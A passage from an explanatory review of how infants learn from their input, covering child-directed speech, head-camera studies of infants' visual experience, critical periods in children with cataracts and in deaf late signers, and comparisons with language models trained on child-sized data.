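| Orangutans | 0.09 | 219 | 0.69 |
| Bonobos | 0.05 | 399 | 9.41 |

For gorillas, the researchers had data only on mothers' calls, and human mothers addressed their infants 31 times as often as gorilla mothers did. Human infants could overhear only two to three times as much vocal communication as young bonobos and chimpanzees. So these species differ much more in how much others address to the infant than in how much vocal communication goes on around it.

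The multiples are very uncertain because the apes' rates are close to zero. The 95% interval for bonobos runs from 0.01 to 0.11, which would put the human rate anywhere from under 200 to nearly 2,000 times as high. The observers stood at least seven metres from the apes and may have missed quiet calls, while the human recordings mostly covered times when the child was awake and had company. Correcting for these problems could reduce the difference but would hardly remove it. The comparison also leaves out gestures, which apes may direct at their infants more often than calls.

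All the other great apes rarely vocalise to their infants, so this behaviour probably expanded enormously in the human line after it split from the line leading to chimpanzees and bonobos. Wegdell and colleagues infer that the earliest members of the human line learned whatever they needed to know about communicating mainly by overhearing others.

This doesn't show that human infants need to be spoken to, because the study measured what infants hear, not what they learn from it. Apes' calls also seem to be much more fixed by their genes than human language is, so an ape mother has less to teach. Talking to infants may have spread because it helped them learn, as the researchers think likely. But adults who had acquired language for other reasons might have used it with their infants just as they did with everyone else. In some human communities, children hear little speech addressed to them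 and still learn to talk. Schick, Fryns and colleagues (2022), in *The function and evolution of child-directed communication*, suggest that overheard speech makes up for the lack.

### The dispute over clear speech

Kuhl's case for preparation rested on vowels. Every vowel can be placed on a two-dimensional map by its two main resonant frequencies, which depend largely on the position of the tongue. The vowels "ah", "ee" and "oo" form the corners of a triangle on this map. Kuhl and colleagues recorded American, Russian and Swedish mothers and found that the triangle was much larger, by 1.61 standard deviations, when the mothers spoke to infants. The mothers seemed to be moving the vowels apart to make them easier to distinguish.

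Later estimates are smaller. *Acoustic Exaggeration of Vowels in Infant-Directed Speech* (Lovčević, Benders and colleagues, 2025) pooled up to 35 studies and produced estimates between 0.41 and 0.69, depending on the method. It found the effect in at least ten languages, although some studies of Norwegian and Cantonese found smaller vowel triangles in speech to infants. Cox and colleagues estimated 0.81, but calculated that the true figure could be as low as 0.1 if significant results were four times as likely to be published as non-significant ones.

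A larger triangle doesn't guarantee clearer vowels, because a mother pronounces the same vowel differently each time. Suppose the centres of two vowels are 10 units apart on the map, and her pronunciations typically stray 4 units from each centre. If the centres are 12 units apart when she talks to her infant, but her pronunciations stray 6 units, the two vowels overlap more. Several studies, including Kuhl's, found that mothers vary their vowels more when talking to infants.

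In *Mothers Speak Less Clearly to Infants Than to Adults*, Martin, Schatz and colleagues (2015) therefore measured how easy the sounds are to tell apart. Their method takes two examples of one sound, such as "pa", and one of another, such as "ba", and checks whether the two "pa"s are more alike than a "pa" and the "ba". The score is 50% if the sounds overlap completely and 100% if they are perfectly separated. They applied this method to the 118 most frequent syllable contrasts in recordings of 22 Japanese mothers speaking to their children and to an experimenter. Experts had spent five years annotating the 14 hours of speech, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Mothers’ “Baby Talk” Is Less Clear Than Their Adult Speech*.

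The mothers spoke slightly less clearly to their children than to adults. Guevara-Rukoz and colleagues then tested whole words from the same set of recordings. Mothers chose more distinctive words when they spoke to children, including many with doubled syllables or imitations of sounds, but pronounced them less clearly. Overall, the words were a little harder to tell apart than those in the mothers' speech to adults.

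If mothers don't make the sounds clearer, something else must explain why infants learn them so well. In RIKEN's *Mothers don't speak so clearly to their babies* (2015), Martin suggests that the secret "may be in the infants themselves". This is the view that the child is the better learner, at least for sound contrasts.

The Japanese result also has weaknesses. The children were 18 to 24 months old, while Kuhl's were two to five months. The mothers' adult listener was an experimenter, and people may speak unusually carefully to experimenters. Cristia and colleagues mention a study in which the differences in pronunciation shrank a great deal when the adult listener was a relative. Using an experimenter as the adult listener exaggerates how much parents shorten their sentences for children, and it may therefore also make their pronunciation to children look worse than it is.

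Infants may benefit from the exaggerated vowels anyway. *Mature neural responses to Infant-Directed Speech but not Adult-Directed Speech* (Peter, Kalashnikova and colleagues, 2016) found that nine-month-olds' brains responded in a more adult-like way to a vowel from child-directed speech than to the same vowel from adult conversation. Less careful speech may have advantages too. In *Acoustic-Lexical Characteristics of Child-Directed Speech Between 7 and 24 Months*, children whose caregivers spoke clearly had larger vocabularies at 24 months, but those whose caregivers ran their sounds together were better at processing speech sounds.

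### Attention, emotion and word boundaries

Parents may exaggerate their vowels without trying to teach them. Kalashnikova, Carignan and Burnham (2017), in *The origins of babytalk*, tracked mothers' tongues and lips and found that their movements did not explain the larger vowel triangles. The mothers had raised their larynxes, which shortens the vocal tract. Kalashnikova and colleagues think this is an unconscious effort to sound small and unthreatening. Tone of voice also lets an infant understand some of what a speaker wants before knowing any words. A warning begins abruptly, for example, while a comforting phrase is soft and lilting.

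Child-directed speech attracts infants' attention, which could matter more than its clear vowels, because an infant who isn't listening learns little. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* reports a study across 67 laboratories, which found that infants generally prefer child-directed speech to adult-directed speech, although a handful of laboratories found the opposite.

A preference for child-directed speech does not show that children learn from it. Kempe, Ota and Schaeffler (2024), in *Does child-directed speech facilitate language development in all domains?*, coded 942 papers on child-directed speech. Only 16% of the peer-reviewed studies compared what children learn from it with what they learn from other speech, and almost half of those tested only whether children can tell the two apart. Only 20 studies made the comparison for grammar or word meaning, and they gave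 preliminary evidence that some features of child-directed speech help.

Short utterances might also help infants find words. In continuous speech, the beginning and end of an utterance are the only word boundaries an infant doesn't have to work out. Half the words in a four-word utterance are next to one of these boundaries, compared with only two of the seven in a seven-word utterance. Six-month-olds can already pick out words in these positions, according to *The Edge Factor in Early Word Segmentation*.

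Cristia and colleagues measured the advantage by removing the spaces from transcripts of the Canadian recordings and having nine computer programs put them back. Earlier work with laboratory recordings had found that child-directed speech was up to 15% easier to divide into words. In the everyday recordings, the typical advantage was three points on a 100-point scale. It fell to less than one point when the researchers matched the two samples for length and let software mark where utterances ended. The programs' scores on the same child-directed speech ranged from 10 to 75 points, so the choice of program affected the results far more than the type of speech did.

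Infants seem to gain more from child-directed speech than the programs do. *Testing the relationship between preferences for infant-directed speech and vocabulary development* cites laboratory experiments in which infants found, recognised and learned words more easily in such speech. The programs worked from transcripts, which contain no pitch or rhythm, and they processed every line whether or not it would have held an infant's attention. Much of the benefit to infants may therefore come from the voice and the attention it attracts. A language model that reads transcripts would miss that benefit.

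## The view that the child's own body and behaviour select the data

Smith, Jayaraman and colleagues argue in *The Developing Infant Creates a Curriculum for Statistical Learning* that infants shape much of their own training data. An infant staring at the dog, for example, learns little about cups, even if a parent clearly names the one on the table. What an infant sees depends on where its body is, which way it faces and what it can do, and all of these change quickly. Each new motor skill, they write, "opens and closes gates" to different data.

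A newborn can barely move, so it sees whatever people put in front of it, which is often their own faces. A crawling infant can cross the room to a dog, but sees mostly floor on the way and has to stop and sit up to see anyone's face. A toddler can pick up a cup and turn it over, producing many views of a single object. The child's body and behaviour therefore preprocess the data, selecting and ordering them as a curriculum would, although nobody planned the sequence.

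Smith and Slone (2017), in *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?*, contrast this with the photographs that machine-vision systems were then learning from, which adults had taken and framed to look good to adults. If the data a child selects are easier to learn from, that could explain part of children's data efficiency without assuming any help from caregivers. Most of the evidence on what infants select comes from head cameras, and much of it from Linda Smith's laboratory at Indiana University.

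### Plain walls and bright windows

The youngest infants see simpler scenes than adults do. For *An edge-simplicity bias in the visual input to young infants* (2024), Anderson, Candy and colleagues put head cameras on 10 infants aged 3 to 13 weeks and 10 adults from the same community, and compared 25,000 images from each group. They measured how many edges each image contained, how much the edges shared one direction, and how strongly light and dark contrasted. Software then sorted the infants' images into three clusters. The simplest, with few edges in few directions, contained 73% of the infants' images but 52% of the adults'.

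More than 80% of the infants' images with simple edges and high contrast showed windows, doors, walls or lights, compared with 30% of the adults'. Such scenes also stayed in view longer for infants, for an average of 19 seconds compared with 14.5 for adults. Slow change may help a learner work out which views belong to the same object. Smith and Slone cite experiments in which newborn chicks that had seen only one object later recognised it from new angles, provided it had moved slowly and smoothly.

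The 25,000 images came from only ten infants, and consecutive pictures of the same ceiling add little information. A larger comparison by McAdams, Colwell and colleagues (2026), *Infant egocentric scene statistics are simpler than adult egocentric and canonical natural scenes*, supports the same conclusion. It analysed about 100,000 images from 96 infants and 20 adults, and found that infants' scenes were simplest in the first year and became more like the adults' in the second.

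The infant's eye then filters the scene again. Newborns see poorly, and their acuity, or sharpness of vision, increases fivefold over the first six months, as Jayaraman, Fausey and Smith (2015) note in *The Faces in Infant-Perspective Scenes Change over the First Year of Life*. Perhaps infants face the same scenes as everyone else, and only their poor eyesight simplifies what they see.

To test whether poor eyesight explains why infants' images are simpler than adults', Anderson and colleagues altered the images to approximate the eyesight of an eight-week-old. They blurred each picture, cut its contrast to 40% and weakened the colours. The share of infants' images in each cluster changed by less than 1%. The adults' images became simpler, but fewer of them fell in the simple cluster than infants' images did before any blurring. So poor eyesight alone does not turn an adult's view into an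 infant's. Anderson and colleagues think that infants look towards patterns they can see clearly. If so, low acuity both removes detail from the data and influences where the infant looks.

It is less obvious how a three-week-old could choose what it sees, since it cannot leave the cot and turns its head slowly. Anderson and colleagues suggest that infants may gradually turn towards a bright window, or may keep looking at one without fussing, so that the caregiver leaves them where they are. Another possibility is that the infant's body selects the data without the infant choosing them, since an infant lying on its back faces the ceiling whatever it prefers.

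### From faces to hands

Faces are the best-documented case of data that change with age. Jayaraman and colleagues collected 72,150 head-camera images from 22 infants aged 1 to 11 months. The youngest infants had a face in view for nearly 15 minutes of each recorded hour, and the oldest for about 5 minutes. Most of the faces the youngest saw were less than two feet away, close enough for a newborn to make out the iris of an eye. On these figures, a three-month-old has been awake for 800 hours and has had a face in view for about 210 of them.

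Hands become common in infants' view later than faces do. *From faces to hands* (Fausey, Jayaraman and Smith, 2016) tracked this change in 143 hours of video from 34 infants aged one month to two years. Smith and colleagues report that when someone else's hands are in an older infant's view, those hands are handling an object 80% of the time. The infant therefore sees many demonstrations of what people do with objects such as cups at about the age when it begins to handle them itself.

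Caregivers might cause this change without any contribution from the infant. A newborn needs constant feeding and changing, which brings adults face to face with it, while an older infant may have fewer people in front of it. Jayaraman, Fausey and Smith tested this in *Why are Faces Denser in the Visual Experiences of Younger Than Older Infants?* The parents of 84 infants noted every half hour how many people were in the room, and somebody was nearly always there at every age from 3 to 24 months. Head cameras on 36 infants showed that people's bodies stayed in view as the infants grew, but their faces appeared less often.

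People were still present, but the images cannot show whether the child or the adult turned away. A one-year-old busy with a toy looks down at it, and the parent who used to lean over the cot may now sit beside the child and reach in. The decline in visible faces may also not be steady. *Non‐Linear Changes in Face Availability During Naturalistic Playtime Across the First Years* reports a more complicated pattern when families recorded playtime at home.

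The order of these experiences might matter as much as their content. Smith and colleagues describe people who were born with cataracts, a clouding of the lens, and had them removed at four to six months. Much of their vision develops normally, but they are permanently worse at judging the arrangement of features in a face. Smith and colleagues suggest that these infants missed the months when babies see faces up close, and didn't make up for them after surgery because they then behaved like older infants and looked at other things. But the brain may also be especially ready to learn about faces in those first months, which would be a property of the learner rather than of the data. The cataracts also blocked clear sight of everything else, so these cases cannot show which missing data caused the deficit.

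### One object in the hand

Infants can grasp objects well before their first birthday, but they cannot yet sit steadily enough or use their hands well enough to play with them for long. Their views at this age are often cluttered. After 12 months, according to Smith and Slone, toddlers sometimes see a series of scenes dominated by one object instead, because they are holding it close.

An object can dominate an infant's view without filling it. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning*, used scenes from 12-month-olds' head cameras, recorded when a parent named a toy. In the scenes they picked because the named toy looked large, it covered about a fifth of the picture, and around ten objects were visible. In the scenes where it looked small, it covered about a twentieth.

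The clearest evidence that children make their own data comes from how they handle objects. In *Visual Sensitivities in Toddlers' Hands Provide a Foundation for Shape Perception*, Pereira, Endejan and Smith (2026) analysed head-camera images from 90 children aged 12 to 38 months. An experimenter handed each child one object at a time and left the child to explore it. The researchers worked out the object's orientation in 3,664 images and compared these orientations with 8,000 random rotations.

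The children tended to hold an object so that they saw its full length. Its longest axis was within 10 degrees of a right angle to the line of sight in 37% of their views, compared with the 17% expected from random rotation. The children also favoured views in which the object's edges ran horizontally or vertically, which people see more sharply than slanting edges. According to theories of vision from the 1970s, such views are especially useful for working out an object's three-dimensional shape.

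The way children hold objects seems to explain only part of this pattern. It is natural to hold a long object sideways with a hand at each end, and two-handed holds did show the full length more often than one-handed holds, 40% of the time against 32%. But even the one-handed rate was nearly twice what chance would produce. Pereira and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment that put objects inside transparent spheres, so that they were equally easy to hold at any angle. The preference for certain views became stronger, which suggests that the children wanted to see them.

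Pereira and colleagues present this account as an alternative to the idea that children learn efficiently because of built-in assumptions. The two ideas overlap, though, because a preference for long, upright shapes is also something the child brings to the task. It is much like a prior, except that it guides the child's hands and eyes instead of the conclusions. An engineer who wanted these data would have to copy the preference or find another way to produce the same views of objects. Adults may have similar preferences, in which case these views are not unique to young learners.

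### A few things constantly, most things rarely

A few faces and objects also dominate what infants see. Two or three people account for more than 80% of the faces that very young infants see, according to Smith and colleagues. For objects, Clerkin, Hart and colleagues (2017), in *Real-world visual statistics and infants' first-learned object names*, examined 147 mealtimes recorded by eight infants aged 8½ to 10½ months. They took one image every five seconds, 5,775 in all, and paid people to list the objects in each.

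The lists contained 745 kinds of object. Seven of them accounted for a third of all sightings, while more than three-quarters of the kinds appeared in 25 images or fewer. Tables, shirts, chairs, bowls and cups were among the most common. The 15 most frequent kinds all have names that at least half of 16-month-olds understand.

This lopsided distribution could help infants work out what a new word refers to. A typical image contained eight kinds of object, so an infant who hears "cup" and considers them all has eight candidates. If only two are familiar enough to notice and remember, the infant has to choose between just those two. Smith and colleagues add that knowing the common objects well could make the rare ones easier to pick out, and that seeing the rare ones could stop an infant from forming too narrow an idea of a cup.

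Most objects whose names children learn early were not frequent in the images, even though the frequent objects do have early-learned names. The median object on the list of first-learned names appeared in only 0.47% of the images, or about 27. Infants presumably see many of these objects away from the table, or learn their names for other reasons.

Clerkin and Smith (2022), in *Real-world statistics at two timescales*, tested whether parents talk most about the things infants see most, in which case infants could be learning more from what they hear than from what they see. They studied 87 mealtimes from 14 infants, looking at 40 kinds of object with early-learned names. On average, each kind appeared in 45% of meals, but someone named it in only 7%. Infants did not hear names more often for the objects they saw more often. That result partly reflects how Clerkin and Smith chose the 40 kinds.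 Each had to be among the 25 most often seen or the 25 most often named, and leaving out everything rare on both counts makes a positive correlation harder to find.

The gap between 45% and 7% is still large. When someone did say a name, the object appeared at some point in the same meal about three-quarters of the time. Clerkin and Smith propose that infants build a solid memory of the cup over many silent meals and can then attach its name after hearing it only a few times. Engineers do something similar when they pretrain a model on unlabelled data before giving it a few labelled examples. If they are right about infants, a count of words heard per object learned would make infants look more efficient than they are, because it would leave out what they had already seen.

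### In the home or chosen by the child

A lopsided record does not show that the infant selected what is in it. If a family uses the same high chair at every meal, the chair will dominate the video no matter what the infant prefers.

Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025), in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, counted how often 14 infants saw each individual object of eight kinds, such as cups, spoons and tables, over 87 mealtimes. The most common individual object made up 48% of an infant's views of its kind, and the top three made up 78%. An infant therefore sees one or two cups from many angles and other cups only occasionally. Ramirez and colleagues also found that a small set of artificial images with this mixture helped a vision model recognise new objects.

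The infants' views were much more lopsided than they would have been if each infant had seen every recorded object of a kind equally often. But this comparison covers only objects that appeared on camera, so it leaves out cups that stayed in the cupboard. No one would expect a family to use all its cups equally, either. Ten-month-olds don't choose the family's table, yet tables were the most lopsided kind, with one table accounting for 75% of views.

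Smith and colleagues give an example in which the child's body and the parent's decisions together determine what the child sees. A toddler who spills from every cup without a lid will mostly see cups with lids, because the parent chooses those cups to avoid spills.

Giving every child the same toys comes closer to isolating the child's own choices. In *Near-Zipfian Distribution is Prevalent in Infant Input*, Kaplan and Yu watched 35 parents and children play with 27 toys in a laboratory furnished like a home. The children were 14 to 31 months old and wore eye-trackers, which record where a person is looking and what is in front of them.

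In a Zipfian distribution, an item's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. If a child looks at a favourite toy for 60 seconds, they look at the next four favourites for 30, 20, 15 and 12 seconds. The favourite takes 44% of the child's looking, compared with 20% if the child looked at all five equally. Word frequencies in most languages come close to this pattern. Kaplan and Yu used a more flexible version, in which the frequency of the item at rank *r* is proportional to 1/(*r* + β)<sup>α</sup>. A larger α makes the curve steeper, and β adjusts the curve for the highest-ranked items.

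For each toy, Kaplan and Yu calculated the share of its time in view that the child spent looking at it, so a toy could not score highly just by being in view. The average was 13% and the median 6%, so a few toys got most of the attention. Touching was just as lopsided. The fitted curve closely matched individual children's looking, with an average correlation of 0.98.

This is better evidence of selection than the mealtime videos provide. It is weaker evidence that the distribution is Zipfian. Ranking the toys from most to least watched guarantees a falling curve, and with two parameters to adjust for each child, a Zipfian curve would fit many lopsided distributions well. The sessions also lasted only about eight minutes, and in that time even a child with no favourites might linger over the first toy they picked up.

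Kaplan and Yu conclude that the words children hear while looking at a toy are even more skewed than parents' nouns and verbs in general, which would mean that the child's looking increases the skew in the parent's speech. Their figures only partly support this. The words heard during looking fitted the near-Zipfian curve better, but their average skewness, a direct measure of how lopsided a distribution is, was slightly lower than that of the nouns and verbs in general (4.63 against 4.89).

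### Separating the child from the caregiver

Parents were in the playroom too, picking up toys, talking about them and holding them out. *How do infants start learning object names in a sea of clutter?* proposes that parent and infant choose the toys jointly, returning often to a few and only occasionally exploring the rest. A parent who wiggles a toy hippo may attract the child's gaze, and a child who reaches for the hippo may lead the parent to pick it up, so recordings of the two together cannot easily show who started the exchange.

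Zhang and Yu did without a live caregiver and showed 49 infants, aged about 12 months, the same 44 still scenes from other infants' head cameras. Some infants heard a sentence naming one of the toys, and others saw the scenes in silence. The infants looked selectively, and were more likely to look at a toy that stood out in the picture. Hearing a toy's name made no difference to whether they looked at it, even if they already knew the word.

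Infants at this age do select, but an object's visual prominence strongly influences what they select. A child can make a cup prominent by lifting it, and a parent can do so by holding it out. Zhang and Yu cite research in which both children and parents influenced how objects appeared in infants' views. The view that the child selects the data therefore overlaps with the view that caregivers prepare them. Pereira and colleagues' study separates the two better than most, because the experimenter supplied the object but the child decided how to turn it.

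Head-camera video is a fair guide to what a child could see, but it overstates what the child takes in, because it records where the head points rather than where the eyes look. The two usually agree. Pereira and colleagues report that when young children handle objects, 80% of their gaze falls within 20 degrees of the centre of the picture. But in Kaplan and Yu's playroom, even a child's favourite toy got the child's gaze for only 60% of the time it was visible. In the eye-tracking studies in *Making Machine Learning Accessible for Developmental Science*, faces received just 2% to 12% of children's visual attention.

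Parents also decided when to record. Jayaraman and colleagues asked them to record four to six hours of video within two weeks, while the infant was awake and alert, and 84% of the video they received was from the home. An infant has been awake for about 3,100 hours by 11 months, so a few hours that suited the parents may miss a good deal, including crying, car journeys and visits to relatives. For SAYCam, a set of recordings from three children, researchers encouraged families to keep a stricter schedule of one hour a week at a fixed time and another at a random time (*Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?*, 2025). A newer collection, BabyView, has more than 800 hours from 31 children aged 6 to 30 months (*EgoBabyVLM*, 2026), so a few unusual families affect it less.

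Nearly all the infants in the Indiana studies came from one Midwestern county. Their homes have plain walls, large windows and high chairs, and usually few people live there, so the simple scenes and few familiar faces might reflect American housing more than infancy. *Comparing early face experiences across two communities* (Colwell and Smith, 2026) examined 112,000 images from 44 infants in a US town and a densely populated fishing village in India. The Indian infants saw more different people but fewer faces overall. In both places, though, faces became rarer and more distant over the first year, and most of the faces an infant saw belonged to the same few people.

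## The view that all children get the same essential data

Infants in an Indian fishing village and an American town grow up in very different homes, but in both places they mostly see the faces of a few people, and see faces less often as they get older. Perhaps basic abilities depend only on such shared experiences. Nearly every child sees edges and shadows, sees dropped things fall, and lives among people who talk to one another. If infants' brains have evolved to learn from exactly these things, it makes little difference whether the family owns picture books or how often a parent names a cup. The essential data would then be standardised in the sense that every child gets them without anyone arranging it.

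### Experience that the brain expects

*Experience and Brain Development* (Greenough, Black and Wallace, 1987) distinguishes two ways in which experience shapes the brain. Experience-expectant development relies on information that has been available to all members of a species for much of its evolution, such as the edges of objects. Experience-dependent development stores information that differs between individuals, such as where to find food or the names of neighbours.

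They proposed a different mechanism for each. In experience-expectant development, the young brain grows more synapses than it can keep, and activity caused by experience determines which ones survive. The "expectation" is this surplus of synapses. In experience-dependent development, new synapses form at any age in response to events. Rats that grew up with companions and a changing set of toys had 20% to 25% more synapses per neuron in part of the visual cortex than rats that grew up alone in bare cages.

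Kittens show how expected experience affects the brain. When they first open their eyes, fewer than half the neurons in their primary visual cortex respond selectively to an object's angle or direction of movement. After several weeks in normal light, nearly all do. Without patterned light, the neurons gradually lose this selectivity. Cats raised under a strobe light, which made them see the world as a series of still pictures, had far fewer neurons sensitive to movement.

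Relying on experience in this way is risky, because an animal that misses it may never see properly. Greenough and colleagues argue that it also has an advantage, because genes need only "roughly outline" the wiring and experience can fill in the details more precisely. The brain can also stay sensitive for longer, to some extent, when the data comes late. Covering one eye has almost no effect on a kitten after three or four months of normal sight, but kittens kept in the dark for their first six to ten months were still highly sensitive to it.

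Most of this evidence comes from the visual systems of animals, and Greenough and colleagues warn that other parts of the brain may work differently. The theory also implies that standardising data doesn't by itself make them more useful. A machine doesn't learn faster from falling cups just because every other machine has seen them fall. Human infants might learn faster from such shared data, because evolution had millions of years to adapt them to data that were always there.

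### The poverty of the stimulus

Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky also think that the details of upbringing matter little for grammar, but for nearly the opposite reason. According to Greenough and colleagues, the environment supplies what the brain needs to complete its wiring. According to the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, no child hears enough to work out the grammar, so inborn knowledge must supply the rest. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set out the argument in five steps:

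1. A child has to find the correct rule among many possible ones.
2. The language a child hears is finite, noisy and sometimes misleading, and doesn't rule out most of the alternatives.
3. Children reliably arrive at the correct rule anyway.
4. It is unclear how a general-purpose learner could do this from the same input.
5. Children must therefore have inborn biases that are specific to language.

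The classic example is the yes-or-no question. A child could turn "The man will leave" into a question by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary, and either rule gives "Will the man leave?" But for "The man who did read the book will leave", moving the first auxiliary gives the ungrammatical "Did the man who read the book will leave?" Children consistently move the main clause's auxiliary from about age four and a half, although the sentences that could teach them this rule make up less than 0.1% of child-directed speech.

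A rate of 0.1% is low, but it may not be low enough for the argument. At Frank's upper bound of a million words a month, and about four words per utterance, it would amount to 250 sentences a month. A child who hears a tenth as much would still hear 25. The second step therefore depends on how much a learner can learn from a few examples.

Yang and colleagues tested whether models need such examples. They assembled 10 million to 50 million words of the kind of language children encounter, removed the sentences that directly demonstrate four rules, and trained models on the rest. They then tested the models on minimal pairs, where guessing would score 50%. The table compares the scores of a transformer, the type of network behind modern chatbots, with those of GPT-2, a 2019 model with a similar design that was trained on far more text.

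| Example of an error to reject | Age at which children learn the rule | 10 million words | 50 million words | GPT-2 (40 gigabytes of text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Did the man who read the book will leave?" | 3 to 5 | 55.7% | 53.8% | 78.7% |
| "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" | 3 to 6 | 68.2% | 72.2% | 95.1% |
| "The boy said the girl likes himself." | 3 to 6 | 52.8% | 65.1% | 77.5% |
| "Who do you wanna laugh?" | 3 to 4 | 77.7% | 84.9% | 43.6% |

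All four scores at 10 million words are better than guessing, which Yang and colleagues take as evidence that inborn grammar isn't the only possible route to these rules. But the scores on questions and "wanna" are weak evidence, because a model can beat chance on both tests without learning anything about sentence structure. A much simpler program, which predicts each word from the previous four, scored 60.7% on questions and 77.4% on "wanna" after training on the same 10 million words. The transformer's score on questions also did not improve with more data.

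GPT-5.4, a far larger and more recent model, scores above 90% on every kind of sentence in the test. So a machine can learn these rules from enough text, but Yang and colleagues' models did not learn them well from the amount of language a child gets.

If children owe their advantage to inborn biases, similar biases should help a model. Yang and colleagues tested three, each in a different model. They trained one model on an artificial language of nested brackets before its main training, steered another's attention along the grammatical structure of each sentence, and made a third favour nearby words early in training to imitate a young child's short memory. The biases improved the models' grammar in general but didn't consistently help with the four rules. Children may have better biases, but nobody has identified them yet.

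An inborn grammatical bias would also have to work for any language. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, tested whether a model can acquire such a bias from its first language. The models first learned from text with plenty of evidence that a verb agrees with its subject and not with the nearest noun, as in "Dogs on the donkey play", and then learned English from sentences without such evidence. The earlier evidence raised their accuracy on English agreement by 5.5 points when the first language was also English, but by only 1.7 points when it was German and 0.5 when it was Japanese. The benefit disappeared when the two stages used the same English text but had no tokens in common. The models seem to have tied the rule to particular words instead of learning one they could apply to a new language.

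### Children who first see clearly after months of blur

If the brain relies on certain experiences, a child who misses them should suffer lasting harm, even if plenty of similar data arrive later. Children born with dense cataracts in both eyes provide a test of this prediction, because the cataracts block all patterned vision until surgeons remove them. *Critical periods re-examined* (Maurer, 2017) reviews studies of children who had this surgery within their first nine months and then wore contact lenses to focus their vision.

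Within ten minutes of first seeing clearly, the infants' vision was about as sharp as a newborn's, whatever their age. So the usual improvement over the first months depends on seeing. After an hour, their vision was measurably sharper, which does not happen in infants with normal eyes. Nearly all reached the normal range by their first birthday. These infants evidently learned more from an hour of sight than other infants do, because their brains had become more ready to learn from it.

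After their initial recovery, the patients' eyesight stopped improving at about age two, whereas normal eyesight becomes about four times sharper between two and seven. Even those who had missed only their first two months of normal vision had a deficit that seemed permanent. As adults, patients could tell which way a cloud of dots was drifting only if at least 40% of the dots moved together, while people with normal eyes needed 8%. People who developed cataracts later, even before their first birthday, had normal motion perception as adults. Infants cannot detect the direction of motion until they are two or three months old, so the early data seem to prepare the brain for an ability it doesn't yet have.

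The patients were worse at judging the spacing of facial features, but they could still tell a face from a non-face, recognise most expressions, and see which way a person was walking from a few moving points. Maurer observes that these abilities are already present in a simple form at birth. But the patients' brains responded abnormally strongly when they picked out faces, so they may have been using a different process to do it.

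Early vision can also determine whether people use an ability without prompting. When sighted people cross their hands, they often misjudge which hand was touched first, because they automatically link each touch to the place where they would see it. *A Sensitive Period for Automaticity Rather than Ability* (Badde, Sourav and colleagues, 2026) found that people born with cataracts didn't make this mistake when they felt only touches, but did when the touches were mixed with sounds, which forced them to attend to places in the room. This suggests they could link touch to visual space but didn't do so by default.

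Later experience still helps. Maurer describes seven adults who played a first-person shooting game for 40 hours and improved at seeing detail, motion and faces, although none reached normal levels. *Bridging neurobiological mechanisms and translational applications in cognitive science* reports improvements in patients who had surgery between the ages of 7 and 17. Even after decades of ordinary sight, the patients could not fully make up for the few months they had missed.

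### Deaf children who meet language late

A deaf child whose hearing family doesn't sign may have toys, affection and company but no language they can perceive. In *Argument ordering in simple sentences*, Miles, Hatrak and colleagues (2024) studied 11 deaf adults who had grown up this way and first joined a community using American Sign Language (ASL) between the ages of 9 and 21. They had since used ASL for almost 20 years on average. These adults and 17 people who had signed from birth were each asked to describe simple pictures, such as one of a man pulling a woman in a wagon.

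Late learners pick up vocabulary quickly and combine signs, but these adults had not mastered ASL's basic word order, which is normally subject, verb, object. People who had signed from birth followed consistent patterns, while the late learners matched neither them nor one another. Earlier experiments found that late learners interpret sentences by what is likely to happen, which doesn't help with "The boy hits the girl", since either child could hit the other. Late learners did not have difficulty with everything, and they estimated quantities about as well as other signers.

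After 20 years in a signing community, these adults had probably seen more language than a five-year-old has heard, yet five-year-olds know the basic word order of their language. More data of the same kind did not compensate for starting late. This is evidence that young learners bring something to the task beyond the data they receive. But most of the 11 had grown up outside the United States with little or no schooling or special help, and Miles and colleagues did not match the two groups on background.

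A British study, *First language acquisition differs from second language acquisition in prelingually deaf signers* (Cormier, Schembri and colleagues, 2012), controlled for some of these differences, namely deaf signers' English reading and nonverbal intelligence. Among people who had started British Sign Language by about age eight, those who started later judged its grammar less accurately. Starting after that age made no further difference, perhaps because those signers already had English as a first language to build on.

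The missing experience is language, not sound. *Effects of Early Language Deprivation on Brain Connectivity* found no differences between deaf people who had signed from birth and hearing people in any of four brain pathways that serve language. Signed language, like spoken language, can evidently provide the experience the brain needs to develop these pathways.

### Children who invent or repair a language

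Deaf children without access to language invent systems of gestures, called homesign, to communicate with their families. According to *Deaf homesigners can create the foundations of phonetics and phonology*, homesign has some properties of language that are absent from the gestures their hearing relatives make while talking. The children must therefore have contributed these properties.

Part of this structure may come from having to communicate by hand alone. *Simultaneous structures in sign languages* describes an experiment in which hearing adults who didn't sign used gestures to show how objects moved. While they talked, they typically showed an object and its path in a single gesture, but without speech they made a separate gesture for each.

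Homesign is not a full language, and some knowledge of other people seems to require one. Adult homesigners in Nicaragua have fairly ordinary social lives, but *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* found that watching people interact had not taught them that people can hold false beliefs. For example, someone may believe a cup is where they left it after somebody else has moved it.

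Before the 1970s, deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with one another. A school in Managua that opened with 25 deaf pupils in 1974 had 125 by 1981 and 251 by 1983, according to *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)*. Once these homesigners met, their gestures grew into a new language, Nicaraguan Sign Language.

The first pupils did not complete the language. Signers in many countries furrow their brows when they ask a question with a word like "who" or "where". *From Seed to System* found that this became the main way to mark such questions in Nicaragua only with the second group of pupils, who had learned from the first. *Referential shift in Nicaraguan Sign Language* describes a similar change in how signers show which character in a story is acting. They came to rely less on naming the character and more on assigning each one a location in space. Children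 can therefore add structure that nobody taught them, but a full language seems to need a community and more than one generation of learners, which a single homesigner does not have.

In *When learners surpass their models* (2004), Jenny Singleton and Elissa Newport describe Simon, a deaf boy whose language input was poor rather than absent. He learned ASL only from his deaf parents, who were not native signers and used its grammar very inconsistently, but his own signing was more regular than theirs. *Examining Impoverished Input* cites him as an example of children who create consistent patterns that their input lacks.

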